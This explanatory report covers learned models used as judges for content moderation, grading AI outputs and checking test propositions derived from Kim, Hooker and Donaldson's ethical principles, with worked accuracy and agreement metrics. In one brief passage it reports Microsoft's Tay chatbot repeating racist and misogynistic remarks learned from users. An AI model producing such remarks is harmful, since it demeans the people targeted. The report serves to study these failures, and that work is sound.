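# The reliability of learned models as judges of ethical and empirical claims

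## What an automatic judge is and what it is asked

A learned judge is a computer model that takes a claim or a piece of text and returns a verdict, such as "true" or "breaks the rule". Unlike a hand-written filter, it learns how to reach a verdict by training on large amounts of data. Companies and researchers use such models to check facts, moderate online discussion and grade the output of other AI systems. Learned judges are also relevant to machine ethics, the field that studies how to build ethical constraints into software agents, because some proposals there derive a claim about the world from an ethical principle and then need a way to check whether the claim is true.

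This report uses one small example throughout. An internet forum has a rule that members must not insult one another. Under a post about diets, a member writes, "Only an idiot would believe this." Somebody has to decide whether the comment stays up, but a large forum gets too many comments for volunteers to read.

### Two kinds of judge

One way to automate the decision is to collect examples and train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into fixed categories. Wikipedia has a rule much like the forum's, against personal attacks, and Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016), in *Ex Machina*, built a classifier for it. They took about 116,000 comments from discussion pages and asked at least ten crowd workers whether each one contained a personal attack or harassment. A program then counted the short strings of characters in each comment, a method that copes well with the odd spellings common in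 abuse. Training adjusted the weights on those counts until the model's output came close to the share of workers who had called the comment an attack. For a new comment, the finished model returns a score between 0 and 1 that roughly predicts that share. Wulczyn and colleagues classed a comment as an attack if its score was above 0.425, the threshold at which wrongly flagged comments and missed attacks balanced out, and used the model to label a corpus of 63 million comments.

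The model's input does not include the text of Wikipedia's rule. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that traditional classifiers in general learn a policy only from labelled examples, so they have to be retrained when the policy changes. If the forum decides to allow insults to public figures, editing the rules page will not change its classifier.

The other kind of judge is a general language model that receives the rule in writing. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a common form. The operator combines an instruction, the policy and the comment into one prompt. The model assigns a probability to the answer "violation", and a threshold turns that probability into a decision. Other set-ups take the verdict from the model's written reply instead. In Mozilla.ai's documentation for *gpt-oss-safeguard*, a model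 of this type, the policy goes into the system message (the standing instructions that come before the content). The model then writes some reasoning and ends its reply with VIOLATION or SAFE.

For the forum, the prompt might define an insult as a remark that belittles a member rather than the member's argument, and add that quoting someone else's insult does not count. A list of criteria like this is called a rubric, and it settles cases that the word "insult" alone leaves open. The rubric in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023), written for human labellers of Reddit comments, counts condescension and accusations of stupidity as personal attacks, but counts a merely rude comment only if it does not engage with the comment it answers. The remark about idiots would count as a personal attack for the accusation alone. Real policies are much longer.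 Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, counted about 3,000 words in the policy of the social network Bluesky and 26,000 in Meta's.

The format of the question also varies. In the survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), *From Generation to Judgment*, a judge may receive one text or several to compare, and may return a score, a ranking or a choice of the best. *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of how well language models respect human rights, has its judges give each answer a label, "aligned" or "misaligned", and a rating from 1 to 9.

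The two kinds overlap. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) trained a fairly small language model specifically for content labelling, but it applies whichever written policy the operator supplies. A prompted model can also work from examples. When Majumdar and colleagues gave models past moderation decisions in place of the detailed policy, the best model did almost exactly as well as it had with the written rules, though at nearly three times the cost.

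Neither kind is always better. OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform its policy-reading models, which are also slow and expensive to run. In some areas, OpenAI uses a small, fast classifier to pick out content that might matter and sends only that content to the larger model.

### Facts, norms and sentences that mix them

An empirical claim is a claim about how the world is, was, will be or would be, and evidence can bear on it. Examples are "The comment contains the word 'idiot'" and "The member who wrote the diet post stopped posting for a month." A normative claim is about what is right, wrong, permitted or required, for example "Members ought to treat each other with respect." The usual view, which goes back to David Hume, is that empirical claims can't establish a normative claim without a normative premise.

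"This comment is abusive" is hard to classify as either an empirical or an ethical claim. It describes the comment, since a polite correction could not count as abuse, and it also condemns it. Philosophers call such words thick terms, and "rude" is a standard example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* recounts a 1958 argument by Philippa Foot that these words bridge Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". Foot argued that anyone who accepts that a remark causes offence by indicating lack of respect must, to be consistent, also accept that it is rude. Her argument thus moves from a factual claim to a condemnation.

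Critics answer that the same reasoning would force anyone who agrees that something is an overt sexual display to condemn it as lewd, yet plenty of people accept the description and see nothing to condemn. Foot's side replies that declining to use a word does not stop it from applying, just as a dried plum is a prune whatever one prefers to call it. The dispute remains open, and it affects what a judge of abuse can establish. Evidence can show that the comment hurt its target and that the target took it as contempt. Whether that is enough to show that the comment was abusive, with the condemnation included, depends on who is right about thick terms.

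Sentences that look like plain science can also mix empirical and ethical claims. "Abusive comments drive members away" can be tested, but only after someone has decided which comments are abusive. Alexandrova, in *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?*, calls such generalizations mixed claims. LSE's *Value-Added Science* defines a mixed claim as an empirical claim with at least one variable whose definition presupposes a value judgement. Alexandrova does not want to purge mixed claims from science, and argues for principles on how to use them properly.

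Perspective API, a widely used judge, shows what can go wrong without such principles. It is a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that has scored comments for "toxicity" since 2017. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave the discussion, which combines an evaluation with a prediction. But *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) points out that the instructions for labelling the training data let people call a comment toxic if it met either condition. A high score may therefore mean that a comment is rude, that it is likely to drive people away, or both, and users can't tell which from the score. The prediction is also doubtful, because the paper cites an experiment in which removing toxic content from people's feeds reduced the time they spent on the site.

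### Four questions

Much confusion about learned judges comes from treating different questions as one. On the forum, at least four can come up.

- *Is this statement true?* A member writes that the town council closed the library in May. The verdict "true" is correct if the council did close the library in May.
- *What would people do or suffer?* The moderators want to know whether members would leave if comments like the one about idiots stayed up. An answer is correct if those members really would leave, which the forum could find out by leaving the comments up, and otherwise can only estimate.
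- *Was this rule broken?* The answer is correct if the rule, properly interpreted by whoever has authority over it, covers the comment.
- *Is this act wrong?* The verdict "wrong" is correct if writing the comment was in fact morally wrong, supposing that there are facts of that kind.

The answer to the question about the rule can change while the text stays the same. *Case as Judge* (2026), which proposes moderating posts by looking up similar past cases, uses a dataset of 50,000 posts. A policy change altered the correct label for 10,000 of them. Models and people can also disagree about how to apply a fixed rule. Majumdar and colleagues looked at Bluesky posts that one model labelled "rude" and another considered safe under the same policy. The first model tended to cite the definition of rudeness, and the second tended to cite the exceptions. Two of the researchers assessed these cases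 and agreed on which decision was better only 40% of the time.

Questions about moral wrongness pose a deeper difficulty, because philosophers disagree about whether there are moral facts for an answer to match. Cognitivists hold that moral judgements express beliefs, which can be true or false. Non-cognitivists hold that they mainly express attitudes such as disapproval, which, like commands, are neither true nor false. A model like Delphi, which researchers trained on people's moral judgements, can reproduce those judgements well, but this doesn't show whether the people were right.

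A prompt's wording can leave it unclear which question the judge should answer. "Is this comment abusive?" could be a request to apply the forum's rule, predict how readers will feel, or judge the writer morally. Such differences affect how people answer. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging facts, judging norms* that people more readily report the features a rule forbids than a violation of the rule.

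### Where judges work, and why scale matters

Moderation is the most visible use, but Li and colleagues describe two others in AI development. In model evaluation, a judge grades other models' answers, which would be slow and expensive work for human raters. In training, a developer's software uses the judge's verdicts to choose which answers to reinforce or which examples to keep, so the judge's preferences can end up in the next model's behaviour.

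At this volume, even a small error rate produces many errors. The Wikipedia classifier flagged only about 0.34% of harmless comments, but across 63 million comments that comes to roughly 210,000, compared with about 360,000 attacks correctly flagged. The share of wrong flags is this high because only around one comment in a hundred is an attack. Newer models have the same problem. Majumdar and colleagues found that 2.7% of randomly chosen Bluesky posts broke the rules, and that nearly half of the posts flagged by the best model they tested were fine.

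A single model repeats the same mistakes wherever it is used, whereas human moderators, who may make more mistakes, make different ones from person to person. Perspective handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, and in Jigsaw's own early tests it rated the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic. Hartmann and colleagues trace what happens when developers use such a tool both to filter language models' training text and to grade the finished models. The filter removes a disproportionate amount of writing by and about gay people and of African-American English, and the grading cannot reveal the loss because the tool makes the same errors again. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day, but models trained on the filtered text will outlast it.

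### Repeatability, accuracy and validity

Suppose the forum installs a crude judge that flags every comment containing the word "idiot". Its repeatability is perfect because it always gives the same verdict on the same comment. Its accuracy is the share of its verdicts that match a reference label, perhaps the decisions of the forum's moderators, and may look respectable if most insults on the forum use that word. Validity is whether the verdicts measure what people take them to measure, and this judge lacks it, since it flags "I felt like such an idiot" and passes "Your parents must be so disappointed."

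Real judges show the same gaps in less obvious forms. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 language models on choosing the better of two answers, showing each pair in both orders. Two of the models, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored above 0.95 out of 1 for repeatability but still clearly favoured answers in one position, which should not matter. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compared two small, older models that each scored the same answers three times. The model that repeated its scores exactly on 97.3% of items followed human ratings less closely than the one that did so on 92.3%. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) still recommends checking repeatability before any comparison with people, since a judge whose verdicts shift with trivial changes to the prompt is a poor instrument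 whatever its average score.

Agreement among several judges is weaker evidence of their accuracy than one might expect. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of human rights cases, compared how three language models and three human annotators rated the comprehensiveness of legal analyses. The models agreed with each other far more than the humans did, but each model's ratings followed the humans' average only weakly. The researchers conclude that the models share a pattern of their own. That may be so, but the humans agreed with each other so little that their average was a poor standard, and a weak match with it is little evidence of who was wrong.

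Accuracy also depends on the standard used to measure it. Wulczyn and colleagues knew little about the 4,053 crowd workers whose opinions the Wikipedia classifier matched, and they acknowledged that Wikipedia's own editors might draw the line elsewhere. A judge can also match good labels for the wrong reasons. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) proposes a two-part test in which the verdict should stay the same when an edit alters only the wording, and should change when a small edit alters what is being judged. On the forum, "You are an idiot" and "ur an idiot" should get the same verdict, and "You are not an idiot" a different one. The judges in that study did much better on the first part than on the second. Simple models given only the surface form of the texts also reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels in five public datasets. Guessing between two answers gets half right,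 so 55% is unimpressive, but 67% is a good deal of agreement to reach without any grasp of meaning.

This literature has no settled vocabulary. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), for instance, uses "reliability" as an umbrella term and "judgment validity" for agreement with labels, which is closer to what other papers call accuracy. Readers who see a judge described as "reliable" or "validated" have to check which property the researchers measured.

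## From an ethical principle to a claim that evidence can settle

In *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) propose starting from an ethical principle, applying it to an action and the agent's reasons for it, and deriving a claim about the world that must be true if the action is ethical. They call this claim a test proposition. They use machine learning only to find out whether the test proposition is true, not to judge whether the action is wrong.

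A forum that worked this way might ask its judge whether insults would still get attention if everyone who disliked a post replied with one, but it would never ask whether the remark about idiots was wrong.

### Why facts alone are not enough

The proposal rests on Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". Spelled out, the argument has five steps:

1. No valid argument leads from purely factual premises to a conclusion about what is right or wrong.
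2. A model that learns from people's behaviour or opinions learns facts about people. "Many people find deception to be unethical" is such a fact, even though it mentions ethics.
3. Nothing about right and wrong therefore follows from what the model has learned, unless somebody adds a normative premise.
4. The obvious premise to add, that machines ought to have the values people have, is unacceptable, because people often behave badly.
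5. The normative premises therefore have to come from ethical theory, and observation should settle only the factual claims derived from them.

In *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018) take the opening premise from the philosopher Daniel Singer. They illustrate it with the argument that not telling the truth is ethical because few people tell the truth. This argument fails because its premise describes only how common honesty is, not whether dishonesty is right.

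Microsoft's chatbot Tay shows the trouble with copying people's values. It learned to converse from Twitter users, some of whom sent it racist and misogynistic remarks, and it made similar remarks until Microsoft shut it down. A developer could respond by choosing better examples. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2019) discusses a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. It might have learned to jostle if it had watched people on a crowded New York street. The wheelchair behaved well because the people it watched did, and choosing those people required an ethical standard that observation did not supply.

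Learning from professional ethicists has a similar problem. Experiments suggest that irrelevant factors sway ethicists' intuitions about as much as other people's. Checking whether ethicists tend to be right also requires an independent way to tell what is right.

The logic is sound, but it shows only that some normative premise is needed. A developer who trains a model on ethicists' judgements could supply one, such as the premise that careful moral judgements are usually correct. Kim and colleagues would object that nobody can check this premise independently. The same objection applies to their own principles, which they explain briefly in the 2021 paper but do not set out to defend.

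Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, prefer stated principles for a different reason. They argue that people are fairly good at defining rational axioms but rather bad at acting on them, and that most biases in samples of human behaviour do not shrink as the sample grows. This could persuade someone unconvinced by Hume, although people who are good at stating axioms of rationality may not be good at stating moral principles.

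### The generalization test

Kim and colleagues work within deontology, a tradition in ethics that judges actions by the reasons and rules behind them. They evaluate action plans, each consisting of an action and the reasons the agent takes to justify it. They assume that reasons that justify an action for one person justify it for anyone to whom those reasons apply. An agent must therefore be able to believe that the reasons would still hold if everyone who had them acted the same way. This requirement, called the generalization principle, descends from Kant's rule to act only on principles that one could will to be universal laws.

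Suppose someone sees watches on open display in a shop and steals one. The thief, agent a, has two reasons. C₁(a) is that a would like to have an item on display, and C₂(a) is that a can get away with stealing it. The action, A(a), is stealing the item. If C(a) stands for all the reasons together, the plan is C(a) ⇒ₐ A(a), and it passes the generalization test only if the following is true:

◇ₐ P(∀x(C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a))

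The symbols have these meanings:

- a is the agent whose plan is under test, and x stands for any agent.
- C(a) says that the reasons apply to a, and A(a) says that a performs the action.
- C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x) says that x takes the reasons to justify the action. The arrow does not mean that the action follows logically from the reasons.
- ∀x means "for every x", and ∧ means "and".
- P means that whatever stands in the brackets after it is physically possible.
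- ◇ₐ means that a can rationally believe what follows, in the sense that rationality does not require a to deny it.

In words, a can rationally believe that everyone could adopt the plan while a's reasons still apply and a still carries out the action.

The theft fails this test. If everyone stole whenever they wanted something on display and could get away with it, the shop would install security measures and the thief could no longer get away with it, which removes one of the reasons for the theft. The requirement that the test proposition be true is ethical, but whether it is true depends on how shops behave. Kim and colleagues suggest asking shop owners how they would react to widespread theft.

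None of this predicts that one theft will cause others. In *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, Hooker and Kim (2019) make this clear for lying. They argue only that the liar's reasons are inconsistent with the assumption that others lie for the same reasons.

The ambulance example works the same way. The plan is to use the siren and lights whenever they would get the ambulance to its destination sooner, emergency or not. If software drives the ambulance, the agent is the software's designer. The test proposition is that the siren could still save time if all ambulances used it on all trips. Evidence that most drivers would learn to ignore the siren is evidence that the proposition is false and the plan unethical.

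The test applies to reasons for acting, so it does not ban whole types of action. Hooker and Kim consider the office workers in Amsterdam who told the Nazi police that they did not know where Anne Frank's family was hiding. The workers lied to avoid tipping off the police. They would still achieve that purpose if everyone with the same reason lied, even if the police stopped believing them, so the lie passes the test.

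The insult on the forum may pass or fail depending on why the member writes it. A plan to get attention with it probably fails, since insults would stop standing out if everyone who disliked a post wrote one. If the member writes the same words to let off steam, the plan probably passes, because venting may work however many other people do it.

### The utility test

Utilitarians hold that an action is ethical only if it produces the greatest total welfare. Kim and colleagues adapt this idea by asking what the agent can rationally believe about welfare, so that an action is not wrong merely because a reasonable expectation turned out to be mistaken. For a given set of circumstances, the test amounts to this:

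◇ₐ ∀B(E(B) → u(A) ≥ u(B))

Here A is the planned action, B is any alternative, and u is the total welfare that an action is expected to produce for everyone affected in the given circumstances. E means that the alternative is available in those circumstances and passes the generalization and autonomy tests. The arrow → means "if ... then". The whole formula means that a can rationally believe that no permitted alternative would do more good. Kim and colleagues add up welfare, but note that one could instead give priority to the worst off.

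Their example is a driver who wants to join a busy main road from a side street without waiting for a gap. In some parts of the world, other drivers expect this and make room. Elsewhere, pulling out could cause an accident, so waiting produces more expected welfare and the test proposition is false.

Local opinion about driving therefore has no ethical authority of its own, but it counts as evidence because it affects what other drivers will do. In the 2018 paper, Kim and colleagues apply the other tests to the same case. Where pushing in is the custom, the plan is generalizable, since people already follow it and traffic still flows. Drivers may also have implicitly agreed to such interference by using the road.

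### The autonomy test

The third principle forbids an agent from adopting a plan that clearly conflicts with another person's ethical plan, unless that person has given informed consent. The argument again uses the idea that reasons apply to everyone. If I override your decisions for certain reasons, you could conceivably have the same reasons to override mine. I would then be endorsing interference with my own decisions, which Kim and colleagues regard as a contradiction.

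Suppose a's plan is C(a) ⇒ₐ A(a) and b's plan is C′(b) ⇒_b A′(b). The two are consistent when:

◇ₐ P(A(a) ∧ A′(b)) ∨ ¬□ₐ P(C(a) ∧ C′(b))

The sign ∨ means "or", ¬ means "not", and □ₐ means that rationality requires a to believe what follows. The formula is true if a can rationally believe that both actions are possible together. It is also true if a can rationally believe that the two sets of reasons can never apply at the same time, because then the plans will never conflict.

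This second way of passing explains why pulling someone out of the road can be acceptable. Person b wants to catch a bus from a stop across the street and plans to cross if no cars are coming. Person a sees a car that b has missed and drags b back. The actions conflict, since b cannot cross while a prevents it. But b's plan applies only when no car is coming, and a's plan applies only when one is. The test proposition is true, so a has not violated b's autonomy. Hooker and Kim (2018) point out in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* that a would have violated b's autonomy by dragging b back with no car in sight.

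### What the judge would have to decide

The three tests put quite different questions to a judge.

| Test | What the judge has to decide | Example | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | Whether the agent's reasons and action could survive in a world where everyone with those reasons acted alike | Would a siren still save time if ambulances used it on every trip? | How drivers say they would react |
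| Utility | Whether any permitted alternative would produce more total welfare | Is waiting for a gap better than pushing into traffic? | Local expectations about driving |
| Autonomy | Whether two people's actions are possible together, or their reasons can never apply together | Can one person cross the street while another holds them back? | The physical situation and what each person plans to do |

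Physical possibility appears in both the generalization test and the autonomy test, and its meaning seems to shift between examples. In one example, a pedestrian dashes in front of a car while another car follows closely behind. Kim and colleagues conclude that braking respects the following driver's autonomy, because a rear-end collision is avoidable, even if avoiding it is improbable. By that standard, the watch theft should pass too, because no law of physics stops a shop from leaving its watches unguarded while customers steal them. The theft fails only if "possible" means something like "realistic, given how shopkeepers behave". A judge could correctly label the scenario physically possible and also predict that it would never happen, so the result depends on which question the prompt contains.

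Total welfare is also hard to judge because it is unclear how to measure it. The 2021 paper gives happiness as an example of something valuable in itself, but does not say how to measure it. The 2018 paper suggests inferring welfare from people's preferences, but calls this inference "hardly foolproof".

McDonald (2022), in *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative*, doubted that machines could do this work at all. He argued that imagining a world in which everyone acts on the same plan goes far beyond pattern recognition, and that judging what is rational to believe requires some grasp of belief and rationality. This objection is now dated, because language models readily answer hypothetical questions of this kind. The open question is how often their answers are right, which depends largely on how well they predict behaviour.

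The 2021 paper provides no evidence on that point, since it doesn't train a judge or report accuracy figures. It says that engineering is not its purpose and that machine learning "can then be used" to evaluate the test propositions.

### Generating and checking the tests automatically

Hooker describes the procedure a little further in *Declarative Ethics for AI Systems*, a short position paper in the workshop proceedings of Nerode and Liu (2024), *Integrating Reasoning Systems for Trustworthy AI*. The AI system contains production rules, each of which specifies an action and the conditions for performing it. A separate program, which Hooker calls a metasystem, inserts each rule's conditions and action into the general formula. For the ambulance, it would replace C(x) with "the siren would save time" and A(x) with "use the siren". The result is a test proposition, which a machine-learning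 model then evaluates.

All this happens offline, and the test propositions never become part of the system's rules. The designer can also collect the propositions into a test set and check whether they are logically consistent with one another. Kim and colleagues consider the generation step fairly straightforward, though less so for the utility test. Hooker's workshop paper reports no trials of the checking step either.

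The method works only if the part of the AI system that makes ethically relevant decisions consists of if-then rules. These rules can still use neural networks, because a rule's condition can refer to a network's output. But a rule such as "if the network recommends the siren, use it" gives the metasystem little information about why the siren is on.

Other researchers have automated a different part of the reasoning. *Automated Kantian Ethics* (2022) implements a version of Kant's universal-law test in Isabelle, software that can search for proofs. Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, gives a newer logic for the same test and proves that the test forbids making a false promise to get travel money. The proof relies on assumptions about the world, including that people believe promises to repay only if nobody makes false ones. This assumption is too strong, because real lending survives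 some dishonest borrowers. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional failures and plans to add terms such as "few" and "most". A proof checker can guarantee that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but not that the assumptions are true. Kim and colleagues want to use machine learning to find out whether they are.

### Is rational belief an empirical matter?

The test propositions are partly normative, because the operator ◇ₐ concerns whether rationality *requires* the agent to deny something. Surveys can show how drivers would react to constant sirens, but not how strong the evidence must be before a designer who ignores it counts as irrational.

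This norm concerns belief and need not be a moral one. A designer who misreads a traffic survey has made a mistake but has not necessarily done anything morally wrong. The objection therefore shows that the judge needs a standard of reasonable belief as well as facts, but not that the proposal returns moral verdicts to the judge.

Kim and colleagues have offered partial answers. In 2018 they suggested polling people about whether a thief could get away with stealing if everyone stole. They conceded that popular opinions can be irrational, but thought a poll might serve as a "first approximation of rational belief". Hooker's workshop paper defines the operator as what it is rational to believe "given available evidence". This definition specifies what the belief should depend on, but still sets no threshold.

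The threshold for rejecting a claim affects the verdict. Suppose the evidence makes it 60% likely that drivers would ignore overused sirens. A designer might still reasonably believe that drivers would heed them, in which case the plan passes. A judge that labels a claim "false" whenever its probability is below one half would fail the same plan. To match the formula, the judge should be asked whether the evidence rules the claim out, not just whether the claim is probably false.

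Moral terms also enter the tests because the utility test compares an action only with ethical alternatives, and the autonomy test protects only ethical plans. Kim and colleagues apply their tests to those alternatives and plans as well, in a procedure they describe as recursive. But the definitions depend on each other. An alternative that violates autonomy is excluded from the utility comparison, and a plan that fails the utility test loses its protection under the autonomy principle. Kim and colleagues do not show that the procedure always reaches an answer, and a judge's mistake in one test can change which alternatives or plans count in the other.

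### How to describe the plan

A dishonest or careless designer could try to pass the generalization test by making a plan very specific. Hooker and Kim imagine an ambulance driver who is late for an appointment with the boss and uses the siren to get through heavy traffic. Such appointments are rare, so if every ambulance driver used the siren in exactly those circumstances, other drivers would hardly notice and the city would have little reason to crack down. The narrow plan therefore passes the test, even though a plan to use the siren whenever it is important to be on time fails.

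They reply that a plan must be as general as possible while still describing the agent's actual reasoning. One can identify that reasoning by asking what the driver would do in a similar case, such as being late to collect children from day care. If the driver would use the siren then too, the appointment with the boss was never the real reason. The 2019 article applies this to software. A designer might write a separate siren rule for each route and hour of the day, and each rule would pass the test on its own. But all the rules are meant to transport patients faster, so the test should apply to that general plan, which fails.

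This is a good answer to deliberate tailoring, but it requires somebody to discover the reason behind a rule before anyone can generate a test proposition. A metasystem that only copies the rule's conditions into the formula will test the wrong plan whenever the rule is too narrow. Hooker and Kim accepted in 2018 that humans would have to identify the general plans and supply the relevant facts.

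The formal requirement also leaves open how to describe the action, since it widens the reasons but keeps the action fixed. Olson's example is a murder described as destroying a collection of cells, which is true but might make the plan permissible. Olson's method assumes that its input is already properly described, which Olson calls "a sincere limitation". Philosophers such as Barbara Herman and Onora O'Neill have argued that choosing the right description probably takes moral judgement. If so, some of that judgement is made before the judge receives a question. On the forum, someone must decide whether to describe the member's action as "insulting another member" or "criticizing a claim". The choice may also affect the judge's answer, since people respond differently when asked about a text's features than when asked whether it breaks a rule.

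Exceptions raise a related problem. *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative* recounts an argument by Thomas Powers that Kant's test needs supplementary principles, which are hard to program because they hold only in general. Powers's *Deontological Machine Ethics* (2005) had considered adding such rules to a simple consistency test. Hooker's workshop paper replies that the generalization principle already allows for context, because it assesses an action together with its rationale, which states when the action is to take place. That may well deal with many exceptions, but it also makes it even more important how the rationale is described.

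### What passing and failing show

Each principle states a necessary condition for ethical action. If a test proposition is false, the plan is unethical, assuming the principle is correct. If all the test propositions are true, the plan has only passed these tests. Kim and colleagues say in their 2019 preprint that the three conditions may not be jointly sufficient, and the 2021 paper does not claim that the list is complete. A true test proposition should therefore never be reported as "this action is ethical".

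*Case Study* (2020), which applies deontological ethics to language technology, makes the stronger claim that an action is ethical "if and only if" a world where everyone does it for the same reasons is conceivable. Passing this one test would be enough for approval, so the member who insults people to let off steam would count as acting ethically.

Necessary conditions face a different kind of counterexample, an innocent act that fails to meet them. McDonald describes two guests at a party who both plan to take the last slice of brie. Their plans conflict, yet the guest who gets there first has done nothing wrong. Kim and colleagues could answer that each guest plans to take the slice only if nobody else has reached it first, so the two sets of reasons never apply together. This treats the brie like the bus stop, but it works only because of how one chooses to describe the plans. McDonald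 also objects that the utility test is too demanding, since a trip to buy brie would fail it whenever some other use of the time would do more good.

McDonald's other cases are plans that, he argues, satisfy all three principles and are still wrong. In one, buyers of self-driving cars agree to terms under which the car keeps them locked in unless they are about to do whatever benefits the most people. In another, everyone agrees that a car facing an unavoidable crash may swerve into a smaller group of pedestrians to save its passengers. If he is right, a system relying on these principles alone could approve serious wrongs even if its judge never made a factual mistake, though this does not refute principles offered only as necessary conditions.

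McDonald would give more weight to Kant's rule against treating a person merely as a means. Both arrangements would be wrong under that rule, but it is hard to turn into a question for a factual judge, because deciding who counts as a person, and when someone is being used merely as a means, takes what he calls ethical insight. Adding the rule might make the tests more complete, but the judge would then have to answer the kind of moral question that Kim and colleagues designed their method to avoid.

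## Measuring accuracy, agreement and repeatability

We assume for now that the reference labels are right. The forum's moderators have gone through 1,000 comments and labelled 50 as insults, and the forum wants to know how well a judge reproduces those labels.

### Counting the errors

Each verdict falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the judge flagged the comment and whether the comment is an insult. For example, a judge might flag 78 comments, of which 40 are insults and 38 are not.

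| | Insult (50) | Not an insult (950) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 true positives | 38 false positives |
| Not flagged | 10 false negatives | 912 true negatives |

This active judge can be compared with a silent judge that never flags anything. The usual measures combine the four counts (TP, FP, FN and TN) in different ways.

| Measure | Formula | Silent judge | Active judge |
|---|---|---|---|
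| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all items | 95.0% | 95.2% |
| Sensitivity, or recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 0% | 80% |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 100% | 96% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | undefined | 51% |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0 | 0.63 |
| Cohen's kappa | see below | 0 | 0.60 |

The two judges have nearly the same accuracy, although the one that flags nothing is useless for finding insults. Only 5% of the comments are insults, so a judge that clears every comment is right about 95% of them.

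Sensitivity is calculated from the insults alone, and specificity from the harmless comments alone. Precision is the share of flagged comments that are insults. In this case, the flagged comments include almost as many harmless comments as insults, which may be tolerable if a person reviews every flag, but not if the software deletes flagged comments automatically. F1 combines precision and sensitivity but leaves out the true negatives, so correctly clearing another million harmless comments would not change it.

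Precision and accuracy depend heavily on prevalence. If the active judge kept the same sensitivity and specificity on 1,000 comments, half of them insults, its precision would rise from 51% to 95%, while its accuracy would fall from 95.2% to 88%. Precision measured on a test set with many violations is therefore a poor guide to precision on a forum where violations are rare. Rare violations also make sensitivity hard to measure. The active judge's sensitivity of 80% was estimated from 50 insults, so its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 67% to 89%.

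### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of items on which the two raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each used the labels in the same proportions but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement and negative for agreement below chance.

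The active judge flags 7.8% of comments and the moderators flag 5%. If they flagged comments independently, both would flag 0.4% of the comments and both would clear 87.6%, so pₑ is about 0.88. Kappa is then (0.952 − 0.88) / (1 − 0.88), or about 0.60. For the silent judge, pₒ and pₑ are both 0.95, so kappa is 0.

Prevalence distorts kappa too. On the test set where half the comments are insults, the active judge's kappa would be 0.76 instead of 0.60, though its error rates are the same. Norman and colleagues found an extreme case in one of their benchmarks, RewardBench, which consists of pairs of answers. Its standard loading software always puts the better answer first, so the reference label is always "A". Chance agreement then equals observed agreement, and every judge gets a kappa of exactly 0, however good it is. After the researchers shuffled the positions, the kappas ranged from 0.62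 to 0.90.

Krippendorff's alpha does a similar job for any number of raters, and it copes with missing labels. It works with disagreement instead of agreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between labels given to the same item, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected between labels drawn at random from the whole pool. The researcher chooses how to count disagreement, so on a five-point scale a 4 against a 5 can count for less than a 1 against a 5. With two raters and yes-or-no labels, alpha is very close to kappa. For the active judge, alpha is also about 0.60.

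### Calibration

Some judges return a probability instead of a verdict. Such a judge is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the outcome occurs, so that about 70% of the comments it scores at 0.7 are insults. One common measure, the expected calibration error, groups items into bands by score and averages the gap between the mean score and the observed frequency in each band, giving more weight to bands with more items. Another, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where an insult counts as 1 and anything else as 0.

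A judge can be well calibrated and still be useless. One that gives every comment a probability of 0.05 is perfectly calibrated on the forum's 1,000 comments but can't tell any two of them apart. Calibration still matters whenever somebody has to set a threshold. In the ambulance example, the verdict on the siren plan depended on whether a 60% chance that drivers would ignore sirens was enough to rule the plan out. A judge whose "60%" means 85% would get that wrong wherever the designer set the threshold. Norman and colleagues could not measure calibration because most of the model providers they studied don't give users the underlying probabilities.

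### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

Their study is still the largest of its kind by their account, with about 541,000 judgments collected in March and April 2026. The 21 models came from nine providers, and their release dates ran from April 2024 to March 2026. The study used three benchmarks:

- MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons that human experts had judged by preference.
- JudgeBench has 350 items in areas such as mathematics and coding, with labels based on correctness.
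- RewardBench has 2,981 pairs, each with a chosen and a rejected answer.

To keep the comparison fair, the researchers switched off or limited the models' built-in reasoning where they could, so the results may not apply to the same models with reasoning on.

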